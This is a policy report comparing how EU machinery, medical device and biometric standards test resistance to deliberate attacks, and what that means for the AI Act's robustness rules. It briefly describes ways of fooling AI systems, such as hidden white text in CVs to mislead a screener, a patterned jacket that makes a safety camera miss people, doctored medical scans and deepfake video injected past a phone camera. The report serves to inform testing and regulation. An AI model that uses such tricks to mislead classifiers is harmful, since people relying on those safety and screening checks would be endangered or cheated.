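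Now suppose the presses share a flaw in their remote maintenance connection. For five years nobody uses it, and the observed failure rate is zero. Then someone finds it and disables the guard function on all thousand presses in one night. Neither the zero nor the thousand can be used to estimate a failure rate, because the timing depends on a person's decision. The second contactor doesn't help either. It protects against both contactors failing by coincidence, but an attack is an extreme case of a shared cause, since a command that opens one can open both.

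Estimating the frequency of attacks from past incidents, much as insurers do with burglary, might work for common attacks on common products, but not for a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

EN ISO 13849-1 does not assign failure rates to software, even for accidents. A programming error is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the triggering input occurs, so the standard prescribes how to write, review and test the program, with stricter rules at higher performance levels. A neural network that misreads a crafted image is much more like a faulty program than a worn contactor.

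Machinery standards already address one kind of deliberate interference. Operators sometimes defeat interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when its guard opens, because the stops slow them down. EN ISO 14119, a B-type standard, requires designers to make this difficult for someone using bare hands or readily available objects, such as tape, screws or a spare key. One remedy is to code the part that activates the switch, and the standard counts a device as highly coded if more than 1,000 code variations exist. The committee did not need to know how often workers cheat, because it specified the attacker's means and a property of the device that anyone can count.

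### The Machinery Regulation on malicious interference

The old Machinery Directive covered careless operators but not hackers. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces it from 20 January 2027. Two points in the regulation's Annex III, which lists the essential health and safety requirements, cover deliberate interference.

Point 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must adequately protect safety-relevant hardware, software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, lawful or not. Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Letter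 (f) of that point requires the machine to keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years.

The terms "adequately" and "where appropriate" are as open-ended as the wording of Article 15. The Machinery Regulation is clearer about consequences, because only a hazardous situation counts. Point 1.1.9 covers a hacker who changes the speed limit of a press's ram, but not one who steals the press's production data. An AI system that screens CVs has no comparable line between harmless and harmful interference.

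### What prEN 50742 specifies

CENELEC's electrotechnical committee for machinery safety is writing a standard for these points. The enquiry draft, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), states that nobody can predict the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability, so the threat assessment must not consider how likely an attack is. The designer must assume that someone may attempt one and assess how it could affect the safety functions.

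For each safety function, the designer sets a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3. The level depends on the severity of the possible harm and on the "attack potential", which combines the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. If a press's guard function has no outside connection, it gets level 0 and no extra requirements. With a moderate attack potential, the function needs at least level 2, because a crushed hand is an irreversible injury. If anyone on the internet can reach the function, it will normally need level 3.

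| Subject | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, programs and devices that can intervene | Authenticated | Authenticated | Uniquely authenticated |
| Integrity of safety software | Checked at start-up | Checked at start-up and periodically | Checked cryptographically at start-up and periodically |
| Input data | Within set limits | Also correct in syntax, meaning and format | Strict checks that also consider context and protocol |
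| Origin of safety software | No requirement | Verified at installation | Verified at installation by signature or equivalent |

These levels look like performance levels, but SRSL2 is a list of protective measures, whereas performance level d limits how often the function may fail. Most of these measures are easy to test. For example, an inspector can alter one byte of the safety program, restart the press and check whether it still runs. This shows whether the measure is present, but not how long a competent attacker would need to get round it.

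The draft treats likelihood inconsistently. It excludes the chance of being attacked, but then describes a significant attack potential as one where an attack has "a high likelihood of occurring". This probably means the likelihood that an attempt succeeds, which is the phrase used a few lines earlier. The difference matters because the maker of an obscure machine could read the table as permission to choose a low level on the grounds that nobody would bother to attack it.

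Manufacturers who already use the IEC 62443 series on industrial cybersecurity may follow a second route, approach B. It requires selected parts of that series, mostly at security level 2, which IEC 62443 describes as protection against attackers with simple means, few resources and generic skills. The required level does not rise with the machine's danger or exposure, so a press connected to the internet stays at level 2 under approach B even where approach A would require cryptographic protection. However, approach B includes the development rules of EN IEC 62443-4-1, which cover penetration testing, and approach A does not require such a test. The draft treats the routes as equal, but two makers of identical presses could end up with different protection.

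Approach A also leaves much of the rating to the designer. According to *Draft standard prEN 50742*, a guide from IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, Annex B has tables for working out the attack potential, and Annex C has worked examples, such as a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. Both annexes are informative. The annex in EN ISO 13849-1 with the three questions about the press is also informative, but a C-type standard can fix the answer for a whole category of machines. No C-type standard can yet fix an SRSL in this way, because the standard that defines the levels is unfinished.

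### An AI camera in place of a guard

The draft covers AI only marginally. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects machine safety. Suppose such a system replaces the guard on the press, and an operator who is tired of the stops finds that a certain patterned jacket makes the system overlook people. The camera is authentic, the software is intact, and the image has the right format, so the press passes every check up to SRSL2. It probably also passes those of SRSL3, whose context checks seem to be designed for messages between devices.

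The jacket also fits poorly into the draft's definition of corruption, which is an accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data. Point 1.2.1 of the Regulation is broader and could well cover it. The draft is meant to support the part of 1.2.1 that deals with malicious attempts, so the Commission will have to check the coverage claimed in the draft's Annex ZZ, CENELEC's counterpart to Annex Z. If the claim were too broad, a manufacturer could get the presumption of conformity for a camera that had never been tested against attempts to fool it.

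### Late again

The enquiry on prEN 50742 closed on 27 February 2026, and CEN and CENELEC told the Commission's expert group in April that they aimed to publish the standard in October. On 5 October IBF Solutions reported that the final draft was out for formal vote. CENELEC does not appear to have announced the result. The Regulation's rules on corruption begin to apply in January.

CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine tool association, asked in January to postpone the corruption rules to 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. It argued that the requirements were unclear, that standards would come too late and that firms would have to go through compliance twice. ETUC strongly opposed the delay. In April the European Commission told its expert group that it did not foresee a postponement, and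 it only took note when a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B". Industry was right that the standards would be late, but the law has been public since 2023 and manufacturers can comply without a standard.

Older standards cannot fill the gap. The Commission is preparing to cite most of the existing ones again under the new Regulation, after reviewing around 670. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reports that the first list should appear before the end of 2026, with restrictions where a standard does not cover a new requirement. In October the Commission showed its experts a possible example, EN 1417 on two-roll mills for plastics and rubber, with restrictions on protection against corruption and on control systems. Under those restrictions, a mill's maker could rely on the standard for much of the mechanical safety but would have to show for itself that any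 remote connection complies.

Makers of the dangerous machines listed in Part B of the Regulation's Annex I, such as hand-fed presses for cold metal, may assess them without a notified body only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. Products listed in Part A, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, always need a notified body.

### Machinery leaves the main list

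An AI camera on a press would originally have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which already held sectors such as aviation. The Act's rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk still apply to products in Section B, as do a few provisions on testing in real conditions and on amendments, but Article 15 does not apply directly.

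The Commission must instead add the AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. These acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and must keep a consistent level of protection. The word "reflect" leaves room for rewording, so the Commission could tie resilience to attack to hazardous situations, as point 1.1.9 does. That would give the drafters of a machinery standard a clearer target than the word "appropriate" does.

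Until the Commission has cited AI standards or adopted common specifications under the Machinery Regulation, the amending law allows a high-risk AI system that follows those cited under the AI Act to be presumed to conform with the AI requirements in Annex III. The maker of the camera could therefore use prEN 18282 if it is cited in time. The presumption will have little effect until the delegated acts exist, because Annex III does not yet contain the requirements to which it would apply.

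The Commission would have to adopt the acts by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the 2 August deadline, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two. If it misses the deadline, no equivalent of Article 15 will bind the makers of AI-controlled machinery. Makers of medical devices don't face this uncertainty, because their products remain in Section A and the AI Act itself sets their date.

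## How do medical device standards work without a fixed pass mark?

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. Like Article 15 of the AI Act, it sets no numerical threshold. The standard EN ISO 14971 prescribes a process for managing risks and leaves the manufacturer to define which are acceptable. IEC 60601-1-2 (EN 60601-1-2 in Europe) specifies electrical and radio disturbances at stated strengths, and the device has to stay safe while a laboratory applies them. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, is normally subject to both standards.

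### A process without a number

Under EN ISO 14971, the pump's manufacturer first writes a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. It then lists hazards, such as a motor that runs too fast, and estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be. If a risk does not meet the criteria, the manufacturer reduces it in the same order as for machinery, first with a safer design, then with an alarm and finally with warnings. It then evaluates the remaining risk and keeps collecting data after the pump is on sale.

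The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. One manufacturer might accept a serious overdose in one infusion out of a million and a competitor in one out of ten million, and both could be following the standard. Their criteria must still take account of the law and the state of the art, and the Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. But an inspector who finds a criterion too lax can't cite a number in the standard.

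EN ISO 14971 requires the risk management plan to include criteria for accepting risks whose probability cannot be estimated, and manufacturers commonly judge these risks by severity alone. This approach suits deliberate attacks better than the failure rates used for machinery. A drug pump manufacturer, for example, would assume that a hacker will change the dose and assess only how much harm would follow. The draft machinery standard prEN 50742 also leaves out the likelihood of an attack.

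Clause 9 of prEN 18282, under which an AI provider decides which risks it can accept, seems to follow the same model.

### An infusion pump in the test chamber

IEC 60601-1-2 protects a device's basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety means that the pump does not give shocks, burn anyone or cause other direct physical harm. Essential performance is any clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. According to the testing company UL, the manufacturer identifies both through risk management. Com-Power, which sells test equipment, advises manufacturers to derive the acceptance criteria from essential performance before testing. For example, the pump's maker might decide that the dose must stay within 5 per cent of the set rate and that an alarm must sound if the flow stops.

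The next choice is the environment, which the abstract of the standard's fourth edition, IEC (2014), divides into professional healthcare facilities, home healthcare and special environments. The test levels are meant to match the highest reasonably foreseeable disturbance in each. In the table, the levels for discharges and radio fields come from *Changes for Medical Equipment IEC 60601-1*, by the test laboratory NTS. The others come from the *Guidance and Manufacturer's Declaration* for Medtronic's Guardian 4 glucose sensor.

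| Disturbance | Typical source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Electrostatic discharge | A charged person touches the case | ±8 kV by contact, up to ±15 kV through the air |
| Radio fields, 80 MHz to 2.7 GHz | Phones and other transmitters | 3 V/m in hospitals, 10 V/m at home |
| Radio interference in cables | Transmitters at lower frequencies | 3 V, or 6 V in certain bands |
| Fast bursts | Nearby equipment switching on or off | ±2 kV |
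| Surges | Lightning, switching in the grid | Up to ±1 kV between lines, ±2 kV to ground |
| Mains dips and interruptions | Faults in the supply | 70 per cent of normal voltage for half a second, none for five seconds |
| Magnetic field at mains frequency | Transformers and power cables | 30 A/m |

Infusion pumps have their own standard, EN 60601-2-24, which raises some of these levels. NTS reports that a pump must withstand a radio field of 10 V/m even if only hospitals use it, and a magnetic field of 400 A/m, more than thirteen times the general level.

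The laboratory runs the pump as it would at a bedside, for example with the tube leading into a container on a scale so staff can watch the flow rate. For nerve stimulators, it puts the leads in salt water. IEC's current edition has separate clauses on simulating the patient and on operating modes. The laboratory then exposes the pump to a radio field swept through the whole frequency range, discharges sparks at the case and interrupts the mains power. If the display flickers but the dose stays within 5 per cent, the pump passes. If the dose drifts further, or the pump stops without an alarm, it fails.

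The standards fix the test disturbances more firmly than the criteria for passing. Essential performance depends on limits that the manufacturer specifies, so a manufacturer that allowed a drift of 15 per cent would have an easier test than one that allowed less. Standards for particular types of device can limit that choice. The standard for high-frequency surgical equipment, for example, changes the compliance criteria.

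Buyers can see the levels in the device's manual, where a table lists each disturbance with the level in the standard and the level the device withstood. In another device's *Guidance and Manufacturer's Declaration*, the two columns match for discharges and radio interference, while the power line tests are marked "not applicable". Buyers of CV screeners would find it hard to make the same comparison between two products, because there is no common list of attacks.

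### A disturbance that does not adapt

The test for the pump has much in common with the clause for the railway crossing camera described earlier.

| | Infusion pump | Crossing camera |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Listed types at stated strengths | Any change of up to 4 steps per colour value |
| Protected function | Correct dose, working alarm | Reporting an obstruction |
| Pass rule | Function stays within its limits throughout | At most 38 of 1,000 images fail |
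| Choice of the worst case | Fixed in the standard | Left to a tester who searches for it |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is that attackers adapt. A phone on the bedside table would emit the same radio waves even if every manufacturer's pumps met the 10 V/m level, so publishing the list of tests does no harm. But an attacker who learns that a CV screener resists one kind of hidden text will try another.

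The pump's test can also cover most of the relevant conditions. A radio field varies mainly in frequency, strength and direction, and a laboratory can step through the frequencies in small increments within days. A pump that passes at a thousand closely spaced frequencies is unlikely to fail between two of them, but testing a classifier on a thousand random changes to an image gives no such assurance.

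Committees raise the levels in response to changes in the environment. UL reports that the fourth edition significantly increased the levels for electrostatic discharge. An older declaration, *Immunity Test*, gives ±6 kV for contact discharge and ±8 kV for air discharge, compared with ±8 kV and ±15 kV now.

Someone who wanted to stop a pump could use a transmitter that produces a field far stronger than 10 V/m, and passing IEC 60601-1-2 gives no assurance that the pump would withstand it. The standard is therefore a better model for Article 15(4) of the AI Act, which covers errors and faults, than for Article 15(5), which covers attacks. The planned robustness standard could, for instance, require software that reads X-ray images to withstand stated amounts of noise, rotation and underexposure, based on what hospitals see.

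### How security entered device law

Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, which lists the general safety and performance requirements, covers deliberate interference. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also set minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security, including protection against unauthorised access. Finally, they must design powered devices to protect, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended.

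These duties suit a pump on a hospital network, where the danger is that someone gets in and changes the dose, but they fit AI less well. For example, a clinic could alter an X-ray image so that diagnostic software finds a disease, then bill an insurer for the treatment. An authorised user would submit the image by the normal route, so there may be no unauthorised access.

IEC 81001-5-1 covers security throughout the life of health software, such as the pump's. It adapts the development rules of IEC 62443-4-1, a standard for industrial control systems. The manufacturer has to define security requirements, model the threats, test whether its countermeasures work, look for known vulnerabilities and carry out penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. After sale, it has to handle newly reported weaknesses. Like EN ISO 14971, the standard prescribes activities but sets no result that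 the product must reach. If a penetration test shows that a tester on the same network can read the pump's logs but not change its settings, the manufacturer has to judge whether the remaining weakness is acceptable.

MDCG 2019-16 is guidance on the Regulation's cybersecurity requirements from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of member state representatives chaired by the Commission. It asks manufacturers to consider safety and security together, because a security measure can itself cause harm. For example, a password on an infusion pump can delay a nurse in an emergency. The guidance lists several testing methods, including security feature tests, vulnerability scans, penetration tests and fuzz testing, which feeds a device large amounts of malformed data to see whether it crashes. It does not specify how long testing should last or how many weaknesses are acceptable.

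Fuzzing is the closest of these to an adversarial test, but it looks for crashes and unexpected behaviour. An AI system that misreads a doctored scan returns a confident answer in the correct format, without crashing.

### Which of these the Commission has cited

In April 2021 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to revise their medical device standards for the new Regulation. The Commission's list of standards covered by the request, *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024), includes all four standards in the table. The dates come from the official list of citations (European Commission, 2026), which runs to 17 June 2026.

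| Standard | Subject | Citation under the Medical Device Regulation | Time since the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN ISO 14971 | Risk management | 17 May 2022 | 13 months |
| EN 60601-1 | General safety of electrical equipment | 17 June 2026 | 5 years and 2 months |
| EN 60601-1-2 | Electromagnetic disturbances | Not on the list | Still open |
| EN IEC 81001-5-1 | Security in the product life cycle | Not on the list | Still open |

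MDCG 2019-16 is guidance, so it cannot give a presumption of conformity.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), dated July, would add standards on sterilisation, condoms and surgical lasers, among others, but not EN 60601-1-2 or EN IEC 81001-5-1. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the draft yet.

The wait is not for new tests to be written. EN 60601-1 dates from 2006, and the Commission cited it together with a 2024 amendment in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026). Something similar may be under way for the disturbance standard, EN 60601-1-2. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry *prSRPS EN 60601-1-2:2016/AA:2026* lists a project to amend it, linked to the Regulation and dated December 2025. The 2007 edition was cited under the old Medical Devices Directive, according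 to the Czech database entry *EN 60601-1-2:2007* (nlfnorm.cz), but that directive no longer governs new devices.

A legal dispute may also have played a part. The consultancy Casus Consulting mentions a pending court case and says it is unclear whether the Commission resumed citing ISO and IEC texts because it had reached a new agreement with those bodies or was simply citing them while the case continued. Standards written from scratch in Europe, such as prEN 18282, should be less exposed to this problem.

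Manufacturers use the disturbance standard despite the delay, as the Guardian 4 declaration shows. A notified body examines most electrical devices that are at all complex, and it can accept a test that reflects the state of the art even if the test gives no presumption of conformity. The industry association MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026) counts 65 cited references under the Regulation, many of which concern sterilisation, gloves or implants.

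For AI devices, the gap also leaves the planned joint documents for both laws without a cited standard on resistance to attack to build on. Neither EN IEC 81001-5-1 on the medical side nor prEN 18282 on the AI side has been cited.

### What the joint guidance says about robustness

The Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives set up by the AI Act, have jointly published non-binding guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on devices that fall under both EU medical device law and the AI Act (MDCG, 2025). The AI Act's high-risk rules for products apply only where an outside body must check the product. They therefore cover AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, the upper three of the four risk classes, as well as class I AI devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments.

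The MDCG guidance covers robustness only briefly. Its chapter on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity contains a single question, which concerns cybersecurity. The answer requires manufacturers to assess vulnerabilities and to prevent unauthorised access and the poisoning of data and models, but it does not mention inputs crafted to mislead a finished model, which Article 15(5) of the AI Act does. The chapter on clinical evaluation treats robustness as one aspect of performance. There MDCG repeats the Act's rule that providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but it suggests no metric or threshold for any type of device and stresses that manufacturers may choose their validation methods.

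Manufacturers have to show clinically that their software works on representative patients. This is a demanding test, but it provides little evidence of how the software performs under attack. Software that correctly reads 95 per cent of real scans from ten hospitals may still fail on most deliberately altered scans, because a representative sample of patients' scans does not include them.

Two other answers in the guidance affect how closely anyone checks the evidence. Medical devices are outside the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, so their makers cannot use compliance with it to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. For classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies may continue to examine the technical documentation of selected devices only. A manufacturer with several similar AI products could therefore put one on the market without anyone outside the company having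 read its robustness tests.

MDCG encourages manufacturers to combine the AI Act's tests and documents with those they already produce for device law, which Article 8(2) of the AI Act allows. A pump maker that added AI to its dose calculation could treat a manipulated input as another hazard in its EN ISO 14971 file. This saves paperwork, but the manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable risk would then probably determine how much resistance to attack is enough.

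### Where device law already protects equally

The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 adds Article 2(13) to the AI Act. This article lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products under Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. The Commission can do this only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act requirement in question, and if the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that specify the systems, the requirements and the extent of each limitation. That is one year before the AI Act's requirements apply to medical devices.

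Quality management is an obvious candidate for limitation, because device law already requires a detailed quality management system and the Commission cited the relevant standard, EN ISO 13485, in January 2022. The case for limiting Article 15(5) is much weaker. The joint guidance states that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and recital 37 of the amending regulation lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks that the AI Act adds.

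The general duty to manage risk covers every hazard, including a doctored scan, as manufacturers could point out, but most product laws contain a similar duty. If that were enough to count as equivalent, the Commission could set aside Article 15(5) for almost every product in Section A, which would be hard to reconcile with the second condition. Manufacturers would have a better argument for equivalence if a cited standard included tests against manipulated inputs.

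Under the amending regulation, notified bodies designated under device law may, on certain conditions, also assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements apply to devices. Once it ends, they need a designation under the AI Act. A single application and a joint assessment are meant to reduce the work of getting one.

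Medical device law is under revision. The Commission's reform proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the version approved by the Parliament's public health committee largely retains the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December. If the final law includes the move, Article 15 will no longer apply directly to medical devices, as has already happened with machinery.

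## Have deliberate attacks been written into conformity tests before?

Deliberate attacks have been written into conformity tests in two fields. Since 2017 an international standard has specified how laboratories should test face and fingerprint readers against fakes, and laboratories have for much longer certified smart cards and similar products against attackers of a stated strength. The adversary in these tests is a person looking for weaknesses, unlike the phone next to an infusion pump.

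The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, also includes some biometric systems. It leaves out systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as a phone that checks whether a face belongs to its owner. It includes cameras that search a crowd for people on a list, where the law allows such searches. The same test method applies to both kinds of system.

### Photographs, masks and fake fingers

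In a presentation attack, someone shows a biometric sensor something meant to mislead it, such as a printed photograph, a video on a tablet, a silicone mask or a fake finger. An impostor wants the system to recognise them as someone else, while a concealer, such as a person on a watch list, wants it not to recognise them. The second edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is the standard for testing whether a system detects either kind of attack.

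The laboratory first sorts the fakes into "species". A species contains all fakes made in the same way from different people, so glossy prints of twenty faces form one species and the same twenty faces on a tablet form another. It then calculates a separate error rate for each:

APCER of a species = attacks of that species that the system takes for genuine ÷ all attacks of that species

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is in effect the attack success rate for one family, or species, of attacks. The laboratory sums up a product in one figure by taking the highest APCER among the species that an attacker of a given strength could make.

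An example in the standard shows why an average detection rate is not enough. A laboratory tests two systems against ten species of fake, 100 times each. The first system catches every fake of nine species and none of the tenth, so it averages 90 per cent. The second catches 85 per cent of each species.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted, species 1 to 9 | 0 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
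| Fakes accepted, species 10 | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Average over all fakes | 10% | 15% |
| Worst species | 100% | 15% |

System 1 looks better on average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species will get in every time. ISO/IEC adds that System 1 is the better choice if something else, such as a guard who would notice a mask, keeps attackers from using the tenth species, because every other fake has some chance of getting past System 2.

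A system could reach an APCER of zero by rejecting everybody, so the standard pairs it with the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), the share of genuine attempts that the system wrongly classifies as attacks. At an airport gate with 20,000 honest travellers a day, a BPCER of 2 per cent would send 400 of them to the manual desk. The identity company VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains that tuning a system to let fewer attacks through raises the BPCER, so the two rates need to be read together.

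The 2023 edition added a figure that combines the two for a complete system. It is the sum of the share of impostor attacks accepted and the share of honest users rejected at the same setting. A system that accepts 3 per cent of masks and rejects 2 per cent of honest users scores 5 per cent. The sum is useful for comparing products, but it gives equal weight to rejecting an honest user and accepting an impostor, and few buyers would agree with that weighting.

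ISO/IEC acknowledges that these rates, measured on one set of fakes, do not carry over to new materials. Ordinary biometric tests use a representative sample of people, so the results apply to other people, but nobody can draw a representative sample of fakes. For fingerprints alone, variations in material, thickness, moisture and age yield tens of thousands of species (types of fake). The number of trials also grows with the number of species. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 error-free trials, so ten species need about 3,000. Most of those involve a person holding a fake up to a sensor, because recorded data often can't replace the live test.

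ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark. Suppliers often advertise "Level 1" or "Level 2" under the standard, but according to VU Security those levels belong to the testing programme of one private laboratory, iBeta, which groups attacks by the time, skill, equipment and cost they require. In the absence of an official pass mark, the levels have become a market benchmark.

### The same fake by another route

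Suppose a bank lets customers open an account by filming their face with a phone. If a fraudster plays a deepfake video of somebody else on a tablet in front of the phone, that is a presentation attack. If the fraudster instead installs software that imitates the phone's camera and feeds the same video directly into the app, bypassing the real camera, that is an injection attack.

The first edition of the testing standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2017), covered only attacks at the sensor and expressly excluded all others. This was a choice of scope, since the first part of the series describes nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system. A bank's app could therefore pass every test in the standard and still accept injected video.

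Remote identity checks made that gap matter. In March 2021 the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published requirements for these services that covered injection attacks, and ETSI, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the German and Spanish authorities also flagged the problem. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* reports that many suppliers had seen these attacks increase but had no common method to test against them. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, CEN's draft standard went to a vote in June 2024, with publication planned for October. CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099) in November 2024, seven years after ISO/IEC had excluded the attacks and more than three years after ANSSI's requirements.

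CEN could reuse most of the existing method, including the idea of species. It splits each attack into a method, such as the fake camera, and an instrument, such as the deepfake, and each test combines the two. Laboratories also have to test the system with honest users. Fakes that a system rejects only for poor quality are out of scope, so a supplier should not be able to count the rejection of a blurred deepfake as a successful defence. CEN goes further than ISO/IEC by including a scheme for rating the difficulty of each attack and a binding annex on how to reach the verdict.

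CEN/TS 18099 is a technical specification, a type of document that CEN approves for provisional use, initially for three years. Only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so CEN/TS 18099 cannot give a presumption of conformity in its present form. CEN was due to ask its members in autumn 2026 whether to convert it into a European standard. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* proposes an international version on the grounds that press reports and research had already shown that the attacks were real.

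The delay is an awkward precedent for Article 15. The people who wrote the biometric standards knew the field well, had a working metric and needed little new theory for the extension. They still took years to cover a route that attackers were using. During that time, a certificate for fake detection accurately described what the laboratory had tested but was misleading about the risk of fraud.

### Putting a price on an attack

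Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The applicant states what the product protects and how strong an attacker it should withstand. A laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work.

The accompanying manual, Common Criteria (2022), rates each attack by the effort it would require. It gives points for five factors, and the total is the "attack potential". The last column of the table applies this scale to an invented attack in which an expert copies a fingerprint to open an electronic lock.

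| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score | Fingerprint lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets known to a few people | Public: 0 |
| Access | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for at least a month or 100 samples | Under a day: 1 |
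| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several kinds of custom-built tools | Specialised: 4 |

The attack scores 13 points. Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the easiest successful attack determines which level a product can reach.

| Points of the easiest successful attack | Attacker needed | Highest level the product can reach |
|---|---|---|
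| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | AVA_VAN.5 |

The lock can therefore get a certificate at level 2 even though the laboratory has opened it, but it fails at level 3. Common Criteria calls a weakness that only a stronger attacker could use "residual". A certified product may have several residual weaknesses, so certification does not mean that nobody could break it.

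The rating can also change while the product stays the same. If the expert posts instructions and a ready-made tool online, a layman can open the lock within a day using standard equipment, and the total drops from 13 points to 1. The manual acknowledges that freely distributed tools have this effect. Attacks on AI systems often spread this way, so a year-old rating may be of little use.

Motivation gets no points, because the manual considers it hard to derive the probability of an attack from it.

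Common Criteria also sets no threshold for how often an attack must succeed. A single successful attack below the claimed strength fails the product, although an evaluator may adjust the rating of an attack that depends on an unlikely event. That rule suits a smart card, where extracting one key is enough to compromise the card, but it would be very harsh for a CV screener. An applicant can hide white text in a CV with a word processor in a few minutes, which rates 0 points, and if the trick works the screener reaches no level. A standard for AI that borrowed the points would have to decide how often an attack must succeed before it counts.

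| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | The error rates and the separate rating of each species | Which species to try, how many, and the pass mark |
| CEN/TS 18099 | The metrics, the attack rating and the rule for the verdict | Much of the test plan, including the fakes themselves |
| Common Criteria | The five factors, the points and the totals for each level | The search for weaknesses and, within limits, the strength claimed |

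The methods also fit together. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a chapter on Common Criteria evaluations, and its single summary figure depends on an attack potential.

### The EU's certification scheme

Common Criteria certificates used to come from national schemes. Since 27 February 2025 the EU has had its own scheme, the EUCC, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Certificates at levels 1 and 2 are labelled "substantial", and those at levels 3 to 5 "high". Manufacturers may not assess their own products. Laboratories test the products, and separately organised certification bodies decide whether to certify them.

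The scheme was set up under the Cybersecurity Act, so its certificates can help to show compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. An AI provider would have difficulty reaching levels 4 and 5, though, because they normally require an agreed evaluation method for the type of product. The scheme started with methods for two types, smart cards and hardware in tamper-resistant boxes, such as payment terminals. It also accepts the methods attached to listed protection profiles, which set the security requirements for one kind of product, such as devices for signing documents remotely. Other products can be certified at these levels only in exceptional cases, and a national authority has to approve the method.

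The requirement that products sold under a certificate be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested would trouble AI providers more. Unlike a card maker, a company that retunes its model every month cannot promise that for years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) revised the rules on keeping a certificate when a product changes and on certifying a series of products, so the Commission evidently saw a difficulty even for conventional IT.

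### Do laboratories agree?

Hard figures are scarce, and ISO/IEC warns that error rates for fake detection are "not necessarily reproducible by different test laboratories". A non-zero rate proves only that the fake can work. Another tester might do better or worse with the same recipe, and practice with the material can raise the rate. ISO/IEC therefore suggests assuming that the attacker always makes the best possible fake. This removes some of the variation, but the result still depends on how well the laboratory makes fakes.

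Common Criteria treats functional testing differently from spotting weaknesses. Evaluators must document functional tests, which check that a security feature does what it should, in enough detail for a colleague to repeat them and get an equivalent result. Spotting weaknesses during an evaluation depends on the evaluator's experience, and the evaluation manual describes it as "not reproducible in approach". The manual also acknowledges that the point values used to rate attacks are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators often estimate the effort of an attack instead of carrying it out in full.

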